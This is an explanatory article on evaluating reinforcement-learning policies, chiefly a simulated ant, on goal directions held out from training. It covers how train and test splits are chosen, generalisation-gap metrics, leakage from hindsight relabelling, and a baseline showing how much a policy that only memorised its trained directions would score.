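# Testing reinforcement-learning policies on goal directions they were not trained on

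## Direction tasks and what zero-shot testing means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. At every time step, the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The agent acts in episodes of limited length, and the total reward in an episode is called the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

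Researchers long tested reinforcement-learning policies in the same environments used to train them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the rest of machine learning, where test data are normally separate from training data. Direction tasks make this separation simple. A researcher trains a simulated robot to move in a few compass directions, then commands it to move in others without further training. If the robot moves in the commanded directions, its policy has learned something more general than the movements it practised.

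### The ant and its reward

The usual robot for this is the "ant", a four-legged machine simulated in a physics engine. Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the documentation of the standard version, gives it a height of 75 centimetres, a weight of about 910 grams and eight hinged joints. An action is a list of eight numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. The observation is a list of 105 numbers covering the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, the velocities and the contact forces. By default, the policy does not receive the torso's position on the ground. An episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each, unless a fall or jump takes the torso outside the permitted range of heights.

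The standard ant has one job, which is to run along the x-axis. The direction task replaces that fixed axis with a commanded angle θ, the goal direction. Write d = (cos θ, sin θ) for the arrow of length one that points that way, and v for the ant's horizontal velocity. The reward at each step is then

r = v · d − control cost

The product v · d is the component of the velocity in the commanded direction. An ant moving at 2 metres per second east and 1 metre per second north earns 2 from this term if the command is east, 1 if it is north, and −2 if it is west. The control cost is usually half the sum of the squared torques, which comes to 4 per step when every joint applies full torque. That is enough to cancel the reward for running fast.

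Published versions add small terms to the reward. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty for hard contact forces and add a bonus of 1 for each step. The bonus does not depend on θ, so an ant that stood still for a full 1,000-step episode would score about 1,000 whatever the command.

The reward also falls slowly at first as the ant's heading moves away from the commanded direction. An ant running at speed s at an angle δ from the command receives s cos δ from the velocity term, which is still 0.71s at 45 degrees. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this slow decline as the reason for a stricter rule, under which the ant receives its full speed as reward if its heading is within 15 degrees of the command and nothing otherwise. With the ordinary reward,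 a policy that has memorised only a few directions can score better than one might expect, and a later section calculates by how much.

A policy whose only input is the observation cannot be told which direction to go. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an extra input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) adopts a formulation from earlier work in which each goal g has its own reward function, the goal stays fixed for the whole episode, and the policy receives both the state and the goal at every step. For the ant, the goal can be supplied by appending cos θ and sin θ to the 105 observed numbers. Each training episode uses one of the training directions. At test time, the researcher gives the policy a held-out direction, one not used in training, and observes how the ant moves.

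Whether a policy can generalise to an untrained direction depends partly on how the goal is encoded. Suppose the researcher encodes eight trained directions as eight on-off switches, with exactly one on at a time. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that with such a code it may be impossible to generalise to categories absent from training. A ninth direction would have no switch. If the angle is instead written as two coordinates, a command of 60 degrees is a point between the trained directions of 45 and 90 degrees, and the network will produce some movement in response, though it may not be a good one.

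### Contexts, subsets and the generalisation gap

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. Kirk and colleagues describe a family of such problems with a contextual MDP, which adds a set C of contexts and a probability distribution p(c) over them. The context can alter anything except the available actions, but it cannot change within an episode. For the ant, C is the set of directions and the context is θ, which alters only the reward because the physics is the same for every commanded direction.

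Training and testing then use different parts of C. For any subset C′, Kirk and colleagues define a restricted problem M|C′, in which contexts outside C′ have probability zero and those inside have probability

p′(c) = p(c) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(c) over C′

A uniform distribution over 72 headings, spaced 5 degrees apart, gives each heading a probability of 1/72. If only eight headings are kept, Z is 8/72 and each of the eight has a probability of 1/8. The ant experiment in *Learning the Plasticity* (2023) had the same numbers, with 8 training directions and 72 test directions.

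The expected return of a policy π over a subset is its average return across the contexts in it:

R(π, M|C′) = average over c drawn from p′ of the return of π in context c

The generalisation gap is the difference between two such averages:

GenGap(π) = R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test)

The definition allows the training and test subsets to overlap, but *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) requires them to be disjoint for a true test of generalisation. Overlap shrinks the gap between training and test performance. If the 72 test headings include the eight trained ones, those eight make up a ninth of the test set, and the gap is a ninth smaller than it would be on held-out headings alone.

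A policy can have a small gap and still perform poorly. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. An ant that twitches on the spot has almost no velocity in any commanded direction, trained or held out, so both averages are poor and nearly equal. A policy that ignores its command and always runs east at 3 metres per second can also have a gap of zero. Its velocity term is 3 cos θ, where θ is the commanded angle measured from east. This averages to zero over eight evenly spaced training directions and over the eight held-out directions halfway between them, even though the score on individual directions ranges from +3 to −3 per step. An average over directions can hide this variation completely, but a plot of return against angle would show it.

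Jeong and colleagues' results show that a method can have a smaller gap between trained and held-out scores yet perform worse on held-out directions. They trained on directions in the rear half of the circle and tested on an arc at the front, comparing their own method with several older ones. On the ant, an older method called Offline PEARL averaged 183 on trained directions and −31 on held-out ones, a gap of 214. Their method averaged 617 and 139, a gap of 478. Offline PEARL therefore generalises better if methods are ranked by gap, even though it was clearly worse on held-out directions. On a simulated humanoid, Offline PEARL had almost no gap, averaging 688 on trained directions and 687 on held-out ones, but the new method scored higher on both, with 858 and 806. The humanoid's reward includes a bonus of 5 per step for staying upright and only a quarter of the velocity along the commanded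 direction, so a good part of those scores may have little to do with direction.

The gap also means little if the test goals are inherently easier or harder than the training goals. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate two algorithms with similar test returns. This seems right for direction tasks, where the return on held-out directions should be reported first, alongside the return on trained ones.

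### Whether the policy receives the direction or has to infer it

"Ant direction" experiments pose different problems in different papers. In some, the policy receives the direction as an input. In others, it must work out the direction, either during the test episode itself or in practice episodes before scoring begins.

When the policy receives the direction as an input, the test measures only whether it can carry out an unfamiliar command. Beck and colleagues classify this setup as multi-task reinforcement learning and note that generalisation to a new task is then always zero-shot, because the policy uses no data from that task.

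If the policy does not receive the direction, it has to infer it from what happens during the episode. Ndir and colleagues show how a policy can infer other kinds of context, such as the mass of the ant's torso. The test episode starts with an empty list of experiences and a blank context code. After each step, the algorithm adds the latest state, action and next state to the list, and a second network uses the list to update the code given to the policy. This method can detect torso mass because mass changes how the body responds to torques. The ant's body responds the same way whatever the goal direction, so the policy can infer the direction only from the reward. For this reason, the formulation in Beck and colleagues adds the previous reward to what the agent observes.

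In principle, a policy can infer the goal direction d from two reward measurements. Ignoring minor terms, adding the control cost back to the reward gives v · d, and the policy has access to v. One measurement narrows the direction to at most two candidates, which are mirror images about the line of travel, and a second measurement along a different line identifies the correct one. The ant's first strides come before the policy has this information and count towards its return, but in an episode of 1,000 steps they may reduce it very little.

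An agent needs some information about the goal direction, because no single course leads both north and south. It can sometimes do without information about a physical property such as mass, because one robust gait can work for many masses. In Ndir and colleagues' torso-mass experiment, agents with no context performed better over the course of training than agents that received the true mass as an input.

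Practice episodes are used in meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a little experience. Beck and colleagues define the "shot" K as the number of free exploration episodes before return begins to count. In the simplest use of MAML, a well-known meta-reinforcement-learning algorithm, K is 1. The agent runs one episode in the new task and adjusts its policy, and its return counts from the next episode. In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained an ant on four directions and tested it on twelve. An exploration policy first gathers experience in the new direction, an encoder network compresses that experience into a task code, and the main policy acts on the code without receiving the angle. Jeong and colleagues also infer the task from a batch of data from the test direction.

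In this test, zero-shot means that the policy has had no training on the new goal and no practice episodes with it. The policy can be given the direction or infer it during the test episode, since Kirk and colleagues judge a policy on its return in a single episode and place no limit on how it adapts within that episode. Ndir and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot in an unfamiliar world. With a few shots, the robot can explore, change its gait and repeat the task, but in the zero-shot setting it has one chance. Some meta-learning evaluations add up return over several episodes while the agent's memory carries over from one to the next, and only the first of those episodes is a zero-shot test.

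Whether a policy is given its direction or must infer it affects how a poor score should be interpreted. If an ant that had to infer its direction runs the wrong way, the inference may have failed, or the policy may have inferred the right direction but been unable to run that way. Supplying the direction rules out the first explanation, so it is the cleanest way to test whether a policy can steer.

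Papers labeled "zero-shot" do not always test policies in the sense above. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) uses an ant with 45 training directions and 5 test directions, and hides the goal direction from the agent's observations. The agent gets task information from a prompt, and the experiment compares a minimal prompt with one made of demonstrations. Demonstrations of the test direction give the agent data from that direction, so the tests that use them are not zero-shot.

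"Zero-shot reinforcement learning" is also the name of a separate field. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describes its aim in similar terms, as generalising to a new task or domain "with zero practice shots". Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define it as allowing no further training, planning or substantial computation once the new reward is known. However, many of these methods identify the new task from a large set of states labelled with the new reward. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that these methods are by design unsuited to zero-shot generalisation as usually defined, where the agent must do well on its first attempt with no prior data. A goal-conditioned ant satisfies both definitions because it needs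 only the new command as input.

### Three policies with the same training score

An ant that does well on all eight of its trained directions could be following any of at least three different policies, whose returns on those directions may be identical. One stores eight separate gaits and uses one of them for any other command. Another blends neighbouring gaits, so a command of 60 degrees produces a mixture of its movements for 45 and 90. A third has a general way of steering and can run at any angle.

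In practice, blending can work well but is not dependable. *Simple Emergent Action Representations from Multi-Task Policy Training* (2022) reports tests of an ant running on equal mixtures of learned directions, with 24 target headings 15 degrees apart. In one set of results, 22 of the 24 achieved headings were within five degrees of the target, but a target of 97.5 degrees produced a heading of 175 degrees.

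Some held-out directions separate the three policies better than others. At 60 degrees, the test cannot distinguish a successful blend from a general skill. Suppose training had covered only headings from 0 to 90 degrees and the command were 200. The policy with stored gaits would run at 90, the nearest heading it has, and move slightly backwards relative to the command. The blending policy would have no gaits on either side of 200 to mix, so only the policy that can steer in any direction would run at 200.

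## Choosing which directions to train on and which to hold out

The directions a researcher holds out of training determine what a direction test can show. Kirk and colleagues describe three basic protocols. The agent can train on one context and be tested on the whole set, train on a small sample and be tested on the whole set, or train on almost the whole set and be tested on the few contexts held out.

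### How many directions to train on

An ant trained in only one direction receives the same command in every episode, so training cannot teach it what a different command means. If it has only run east, it will probably run east or fall over when commanded to run north. Kirk and colleagues note that benchmarks with a single training context concentrate on changes of appearance, where the behaviour that worked in training still works in the test. In a direction task, the right behaviour changes with the command, so the ant is almost certain to fail, and its failure reveals little about the algorithm.

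Training on a small sample is more informative because the test can then reveal memorisation. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels from the full range. A policy can memorise 200 levels, or eight directions, and score well on them but fail on others.

Several recent experiments train on nearly all of their goal directions. *Task-Aware Harmony Multi-Task Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses 50 ant directions, 45 for training and 5 for testing, and *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same proportions. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test of generalisation that checks for little more than memorisation, though they would still prefer it to the older practice of testing an agent in its training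 environment.

For directions on a circle, we can calculate how weak the test is. If n training directions are drawn at random, the distance from a test direction to any one of them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 180 degrees, and the smallest of the n distances averages 180/(n + 1) degrees. With 45 training directions, this average is 3.9 degrees. An ant that ran in a trained direction 3.9 degrees off the command would lose about 0.2 per cent of its velocity reward. The next section gives the same calculation for wider offsets.

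The best number of training directions is hard to know, and the ranking of algorithms can depend on it. In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2020) varied the number of training tasks for a simulated half-cheetah robot, where each task was to run at a different target speed. Their own method reached reasonable scores with every number of tasks tested, even three. Offline PEARL failed with very few tasks and with many, but learned fairly well with 5 to 20. Their agents adapted to data from each test task, so this was not a zero-shot test. A researcher could still use the same design for directions by training separate ant policies on 2, 4, 8 and 16 directions and plotting return on held-out directions against the number of training directions.

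The total number of training steps should be the same in all of those runs. Otherwise the ant trained on 16 directions might do better only because it practised longer. Kirk and colleagues expect extra practice to help only up to a point, since more episodes in the same contexts are unlikely to add variety.

### Interpolation and extrapolation on a circle

The position of the held-out directions matters as much as their number. Ndir and colleagues call a test interpolation if all its contexts fall within the limits of the training contexts, and extrapolation if they all fall outside. For a robot trained at speeds of 1 to 3 metres per second, a command of 2 is interpolation and a command of 4 is extrapolation.

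Kirk and colleagues rank interpolation along an ordered quantity, such as speed, as probably the easiest kind of generalisation. New combinations of familiar categories are next in difficulty, then extrapolation along an ordered quantity, and then extrapolation to unfamiliar categories. They see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement-learning policy to respond correctly to values entirely unlike those in training. This would require something more, such as prior knowledge built into the method or adaptation during the test.

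A test can also combine familiar values of two quantities. Suppose an ant has practised running east at every speed and running slowly in every direction. A command to run north at full speed is then a new combination of a familiar direction and a familiar speed. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. The test is harder if the two quantities never varied together in training.

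Directions need a more careful definition, because a circle has no ends. If the trained angles run from 10 to 350 degrees, a command of 0 lies outside that range of numbers, yet it sits between two trained neighbours only 20 degrees apart. A definition based on arrows avoids the problem. Write d₁ and d₂ for the unit arrows of two trained directions. A held-out direction d is interpolation if

d = a·d₁ + b·d₂, with a and b both positive

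for some pair of trained directions. If the ant has trained on east and north, north-east qualifies, because its arrow is 0.71 of east plus 0.71 of north. North-west does not, because it needs a negative amount of east. The rule is equivalent to asking whether the held-out direction lies in a gap of less than 180 degrees between neighbouring trained directions. An ant that has trained only on forward and backward must therefore extrapolate to run sideways. Sideways is halfway between the two in angle, but no mixture of forward and backward arrows points that way.

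Extrapolation is easy to confuse with distance from the training directions, but one task in Kim and colleagues separates them. An ant trains at 0 and 90 degrees and is tested at 45, 135 and 315 degrees. All three test directions are 45 degrees from the nearest training direction, but only 45 is interpolation, because it lies between the two training directions. If the ant did well at 45 degrees and badly at the other two, distance could not explain the difference. Kim and colleagues plot only the average of the three, so their plot can't show whether this happened.

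The placement of the training directions affects how far a policy must generalize. With eight directions spaced evenly around the circle, no heading is more than 22.5 degrees from a trained one, and every held-out direction tests interpolation. If all eight are instead placed between 0 and 90 degrees, the remaining three quarters of the circle tests extrapolation, and the farthest heading, 225 degrees, is 135 degrees from the nearest trained one. Even spacing suits a test of whether the policy can interpolate between trained directions, while the quarter-circle is a much harder test of whether it can steer in any direction.

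Jeong and colleagues leave a buffer between their rear training half-circle and their front test arc. They space 40 headings 9 degrees apart, train on 20, test on 10, and leave out the 10 in between. Every test direction is then 54 to 90 degrees from the nearest trained one. The buffer prevents easy test directions from raising the average, but it also removes the headings where performance might begin to fail. Testing the whole untrained half would show how return changes with angle from the nearest trained direction.

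### Random draws and deliberate gaps

Early direction tasks had no held-out directions. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML and tested it on an ant and a half-cheetah that had to run either forward or backward, chosen at random. Training used both directions, the only two possible tasks. This suited the paper's aim of measuring how quickly an agent could adapt after one or a few updates.

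Rakelly and colleagues (2019) introduced PEARL in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. They kept the task in which a simulated ant runs forward or backward, and they also trained a simulated humanoid on 100 directions across the plane and tested it on 30. They drew the test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks and began scoring only after two practice episodes.

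The two-direction task is still in use. *Task-Aware Harmony Multi-Task Decision Transformer* and *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer* (2024) both train and test the half-cheetah on the same pair of directions. A good score on this task shows that one policy can run in both directions, but cannot show that the policy generalises to a new one.

Test directions drawn at random are usually close to a training direction, even though none of them was used in training. With 100 random training directions, a test direction is on average 1.8 degrees from the nearest training direction. The widest gap between neighbouring training directions averages about 19 degrees, so its midpoint is on average less than 10 degrees from a training direction. A random draw therefore estimates how the policy will perform on more tasks of the kind it practised, which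 is useful if it will face the same mixture once deployed. To test the policy farther from its training directions, the researcher can leave a deliberate gap. If a 60-degree wedge is removed from training, the direction at its centre is at least 30 degrees from any the ant has practised.

A small random test set can also miss failures. The gait-blending experiment described earlier had two bad headings out of 24. A researcher who tested five of those 24 at random would miss both 62 per cent of the time.

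Fixing the held-out directions before training makes results easier to compare, since no method benefits from a lucky draw. Mitchell and colleagues fixed theirs before training. *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer* reuses the split from earlier papers, which holds out numbers 6, 17, 23, 30 and 41 from a list of 50 ant directions.

Papers should publish the angle of each direction, because list numbers alone do not show how hard a split is. If the 50 directions ran in order around the circle at equal spacing, each of those five held-out directions would be 7.2 degrees from a trained neighbour. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations* instead holds out the last five directions in the list. In an ordered list, those would form a single gap whose centre is 21.6 degrees from the nearest trained direction. In a shuffled list, both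 splits would amount to random draws.

A fixed test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If researchers keep adjusting their methods to improve the score on the same five headings, they start to tailor the design to those headings, even though no policy trains on them. To avoid this, they can use a separate group of validation directions to choose settings and checkpoints, and measure performance on the test directions only at the end.

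### Why trained and held-out scores belong apart

Many direction tests cover the whole circle, including the trained directions, and report one average. That average depends heavily on how many of the tested directions were in training. Suppose scores run on a scale where a policy earns 1.0 on each trained direction and 0.5 on each held-out one. If k of the n tested directions were in training, the overall mean is

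(k × 1.0 + (n − k) × 0.5) / n

The mean over all test directions is 0.55 when the policy was trained on 8 of 80 directions, and 0.75 when it was trained on 4 of 8. The policy generalises equally well in both cases. The means differ only because trained directions make up a tenth of the first test and half of the second.

| Directions tested | Of these, trained | Score on trained | Score on held-out | Overall mean |
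|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 80 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The table also shows two policies with the same overall mean of 0.75, but one scores 0.5 on held-out directions and the other 0.72. A reader who saw only the mean would think them equally good. A researcher could also raise the mean from 0.75 to 0.88 by moving two of the eight directions from the test side to the training side, without improving performance on the directions still held out.

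If an operator will command every heading equally often and the tested headings cover the circle evenly, the average over all directions estimates the return the operator can expect. It does not measure generalisation, so it should be reported beside the held-out average with a separate label.

The held-out average can hide a similar mixture, since some held-out directions may test interpolation and others extrapolation, and the mean depends on their proportions. In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 9 tasks with goals from the training distribution and 17 with goals from outside it. A single average over all 26 would give the second group almost two thirds of the weight. A study of directions can likewise report interpolation and extrapolation separately, or plot return against angular offset.

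### What to compare a score with

A held-out return of 2,450 is hard to interpret without a few reference policies to compare it with. The reward may include a bonus for staying upright, and some headings may be harder than others for the robot's body.

An oracle is trained on the training and test directions together, to show what the algorithm can achieve when no direction is new. Kim and colleagues treat its score as an upper bound. They train one oracle with their own method and another with an older method, VariBad, so each method has an oracle built on the same algorithm. Finn and colleagues used the word differently, for a policy that received the task as an extra input while the other agents had to adapt to it. A goal-conditioned ant already receives that input, so its oracle must be trained on every direction.

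An oracle trained on 80 directions gets a tenth as much practice in each as a policy trained on eight for the same number of steps, and it must learn all 80 with one network. A specialist, a separate policy trained on only one direction, avoids both problems. If a specialist can run at 60 degrees but the oracle cannot, the oracle's difficulty comes from learning many directions at once. If the oracle can but the tested policy cannot, the tested policy has failed to generalise. If even the specialist does badly, the heading may be hard for the ant's body or the training may have been too short.

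This last possibility is a concern for an ant, because running towards one of its four legs may be easier or harder than running between two. In another task from Kim and colleagues, the ant trains at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the listed test directions are the four diagonals. Every test direction therefore differs from every trained one in its relation to the legs, at least if the ant keeps its body facing the same way. A lower score on the diagonals could mean that the policy generalises poorly or that running diagonally is harder. A specialist trained at 45 degrees would help to tell which.

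Training a specialist policy for each of 72 headings would take 72 runs, and more if the researcher repeats each run with different random seeds. Swapping the training directions between two policies takes fewer runs. One policy trains on eight directions starting at 0 degrees, the other trains on the eight halfway between them, and both are tested on all 16. Each heading then has one score from a policy trained on it and one from a policy that was not. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of that heading's difficulty.

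At the bottom of the scale, an untrained policy shows how much return comes without any skill. Its score allows a simple rescaling:

scaled score = (policy − untrained) / (oracle − untrained)

Suppose the untrained ant scores 950, mostly from the bonus for staying upright, and the oracle scores 3,950. The policy with a return of 2,450 then has a scaled score of 0.5. Dividing its return by the oracle's would give 0.62, because that would treat the bonus as reward for running.

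When the training directions form a contiguous arc, the researcher should add a baseline policy that never sees the commanded direction. If the training directions were evenly spaced around the full circle, such a policy would gain nothing on average by running. Under Jeong and colleagues' split, however, it could always run towards the middle of the trained half-circle. At speed s, its velocity reward would then average 0.64s on the trained directions and −0.90s on the test arc. A policy could therefore earn almost two thirds of the maximum velocity reward in training without learning to steer.

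Ndir and colleagues treat an agent with no access to the context as the lower bound and an agent with the true context as the upper bound. Yet in their torso-mass experiment, the agent without the context did better in training than the agent with it. Researchers therefore need to check that a reference policy has learned its task before they treat its score as a bound.

### How relabelled experience can spoil the test

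Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced to learn more from failed episodes, can train a policy on a direction that the researcher excluded from every training command.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they learn from repeatedly. For a goal-conditioned ant, each entry holds the observation, the action, the next observation, the reward and the command. Hindsight replay stores extra copies of each step with a different goal, usually one the agent actually reached, and recalculates the reward to match. This is valid because the goal influences what the agent does but not how the world responds. Hindsight replay requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy did not choose.

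Suppose 45 degrees is a trained direction and 60 is held out. The researcher commands the ant to travel at 45 degrees, but it drifts and travels at 60. The algorithm stores the episode with the original command, then stores a copy as though the command had been 60, with a higher velocity reward because the ant went exactly that way. Learning from the copy changes how the network responds to a 60-degree command. The policy has then trained on that command even though the researcher never issued it in training, so a good score at 60 is no evidence that the policy generalises to a held-out direction.

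Andrychowicz and colleagues count it as a benefit of hindsight relabeling that an agent can learn to reach goals nobody set it in training. Their goals were states to reach, such as a position for a box on a table. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to whole families of reward functions, including ant directions. Its main algorithm draws a set of candidate tasks at random and calculates the latest episode's return under each. For each task, it ranks that return against the returns of recent episodes under the same task, then relabels the latest episode with the task on which it ranks highest.

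The candidates come from the full range of tasks. If that range had 72 headings and only eight were meant for training, about 89% of the candidates would be held-out directions. Using the full range suited the original work, which aimed for a high average return across all tasks. But it can leak held-out directions into training if a researcher adds the method to a held-out test without changing where the candidates come from. The leak could start early, because an ant that has not yet learned to run may stumble in many directions.

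Some methods train on imagined tasks instead. Kim and colleagues mix the codes of training tasks to create virtual ones, while Jeong and colleagues push task codes outwards from the centre of the training set. Both generate experience for these tasks using models learned only from training tasks. The test remains fair because training never uses the true reward for a held-out direction. However, the policy has practised on imagined tasks that may closely resemble the test direction. If they do, a good score is partly due to how the method invents tasks.

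A held-out test can still use hindsight replay if the algorithm relabels episodes only with trained directions. Suppose 45 degrees is a trained direction and 60 is held out. If the agent moves at 60 degrees, the algorithm could store a copy of the episode labelled 45, with the reward for 45, or store no relabelled copy. The buffer would still contain movement at 60 degrees, but never paired with a command of 60. To confirm this, the researcher can log every command used in a training update and check that none is in the held-out set.

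## What a policy that only memorised its directions would score

An ant that has memorised a few directions can score well on the directions between them without being able to steer. To find out how well, we can calculate the score of a policy that always runs in the trained direction nearest to the command. A held-out score counts as evidence of steering only if it is higher than this nearest-direction policy's score.

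### Deriving the score

This calculation assumes that the ant runs at the same speed s in every trained direction and that its reward is its velocity in the commanded direction, with no penalties or bonuses. A policy that ran exactly as commanded would earn s at each step. A policy that only memorised its trained directions would run in the one nearest the command. If that direction is at an angle δ from the command, the policy earns s cos δ, which is a fraction cos δ of the full reward. This fraction is 0.98 at 10 degrees, 0.71 at 45, zero at 90 and negative beyond that.

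Now suppose there are n trained directions, evenly spaced. Neighbours are 2π/n radians apart, so no command is more than half of that, π/n, from a trained direction. If the commands cover the circle evenly, every offset between 0 and π/n is equally likely. The average share is the integral of cos δ over that range, divided by the length of the range:

average = (n/π) · sin(π/n)

| Trained directions, evenly spaced | Average over the circle | Worst direction |
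|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.637 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 0.974 | 0.924 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.981 |

With n trained directions, the memorising policy's score falls short of 1 by roughly π²/(6n²), so doubling n cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. With eight directions, perfect steering scores less than 3 per cent higher than memorisation. That difference is easily lost in the variation between training runs. Jeong and colleagues trained their method five times on the ant, and its average return on trained directions was 617 with a standard deviation of 29, nearly 5 per cent of the average.

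Uneven spacing lowers the baseline. With two trained directions, the average over the circle is 0.637 if they are opposite each other but only 0.45 if they are at right angles, because much of the circle is then far from both.

### Applying the formula to published splits

The same calculation works for any list of trained and tested angles, including those in two more experiments. *FireFly-P* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated ant to move in 8 directions and tested it on 72 new ones. *Adaptive Policy Backbone via Shared Network* (Park and Lee, 2026) drew training directions at random from one half of the circle and tested at the middle of the other half. We calculated the last column of the table from the angles; it is not a result from the papers.

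| Experiment | Trained directions | Tested directions | Angular offset | Nearest-direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8 | 72 others | 4.5° to 22.5°, if all 80 are evenly spaced | 0.97 |
| Kim and colleagues, two directions | 0°, 90° | 45°, 135°, 315° | 45° | 0.71 |
| Kim and colleagues, four directions | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | 45° | 0.71 |
| Jeong and colleagues | 20 headings in the rear half-circle | 10 headings within 45° of straight ahead | 54° to 90° | 0.30 |
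| Park and Lee | Random, from 0° to 180° | 270° | 90° or slightly more | 0 or slightly below |

A policy that only memorised its trained directions would score above 0.9 on the split with 8 trained directions and 72 others. It would score well below 0.9 when the test directions are 45 degrees from the nearest trained one, so memorisation alone could not explain a score of 0.9 on that split.

Jeong and colleagues used headings 9 degrees apart, and the last trained heading on one side is 261 degrees, not 270. A policy that only memorised its directions would average 0.30 on their test. If training covered the whole rear half-circle continuously and testing covered the whole front arc, the offsets would be a little smaller and the average would be 0.37.

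Park and Lee used 30 training directions. On average, the one nearest to 270 degrees would be about 93 degrees away, which gives a share of −0.05. This is the score a memorising policy would get before any retraining. Their method then retrains part of the network on the test direction, so the experiment is not zero-shot.

To put different splits on one scale, a researcher can rescale scores as described earlier, with the nearest-direction score b at the bottom and perfect steering at the top:

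(score − b) / (1 − b)

A score of 0.85 on either of Kim and colleagues' splits is about halfway between b, the score of a policy that only memorised its directions, and 1. This measure becomes unreliable when b is close to 1, because a small error in the score then changes the result a lot.

### Survival bonuses and other terms in the reward

The formula applies only if the reward is velocity in the commanded direction and nothing else. Kim and colleagues describe their reward as the product of the ant's velocity and the target direction, and mention no other term. Li and colleagues give neither their reward nor the spacing of their directions, so the 0.97 depends on assumptions about both. Park and Lee do not write out their reward either.

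Many ant rewards contain additional terms. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists a default survival bonus of 1 per step for the standard ant, as well as control and contact costs. An experiment that builds on the standard ant may include these terms even if the paper doesn't discuss them. The reward can also differ from the published formula, because the documentation warns that some combinations of older software versions set every contact force to zero, which removes the contact cost.

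Let V be the velocity reward per step when the ant runs exactly as commanded, B the bonus and C the costs. The nearest-direction policy then earns this share of the full reward:

(V cos δ + B − C) / (V + B − C)

Suppose V is 3, the bonus is 1 and the costs are negligible. At an offset of 45 degrees, the share of the full reward rises from 0.71 to 0.78. At 90 degrees, where the ant makes no progress along the command, it still earns a quarter of the full reward. If the costs are larger than the bonus, the share falls instead. With a bonus of 1 and costs of 1.5, the share at 45 degrees is 0.65.

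In the 200-step episodes used by Jeong and colleagues, an ant that stays upright collects a bonus of 200 whatever its heading. If the published return of 617 on trained directions is a plain total and the ant never fell, the nearest-direction policy would score about 330 on the held-out arc with no penalties, or about 190 with penalties averaging 1 per step. Their method scored 139 there, which is below both estimates, but larger penalties would lower the baseline to that level. A breakdown of the return into its terms would show whether the method did worse than the baseline.

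Their humanoid is an extreme case. Over a full episode, it earns 1,000 for staying upright but only 50 for running at 1 metre per second in the commanded direction, and it loses 50 for running the opposite way. No method in their comparison averaged more than 858 on either set of directions. If those figures are plain totals, a humanoid that stood still for the whole episode would have outscored every method, ignoring any penalties. Similar scores on trained and held-out directions may therefore show only that the humanoid stays upright equally long in both.

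A researcher can avoid these assumptions by calculating the baseline from recorded episodes. The researcher first runs the trained policy for several episodes in each training direction. For each held-out command, the researcher then takes the episodes from the nearest training direction and recalculates their rewards as if the ant had been given the held-out command, as hindsight replay does. This baseline includes the ant's real speed, penalties, bonuses and falls, and needs no further training.

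The recorded episodes may also show that the nearest trained direction is not the best one to reuse. Suppose the ant runs east at 3 metres per second but north at only 2, and the command is 50 degrees north of east. North is nearer to the command, but running north earns 1.53 per step, compared with 1.93 for running east. A stricter baseline uses whichever trained direction gives the highest recalculated return.

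### Measuring the heading directly

Return combines speed and direction in one number, so a share of 0.85 could come from an ant that runs in the commanded direction at 85 per cent of its normal speed, or from one that runs at full speed 32 degrees off course. Return can also be higher for the policy that steers worse. At an offset of 20 degrees, the nearest-direction policy gets 0.94 of the full reward, while an ant that steers perfectly but slows to 90 per cent of its normal speed on unfamiliar headings gets only 0.90.

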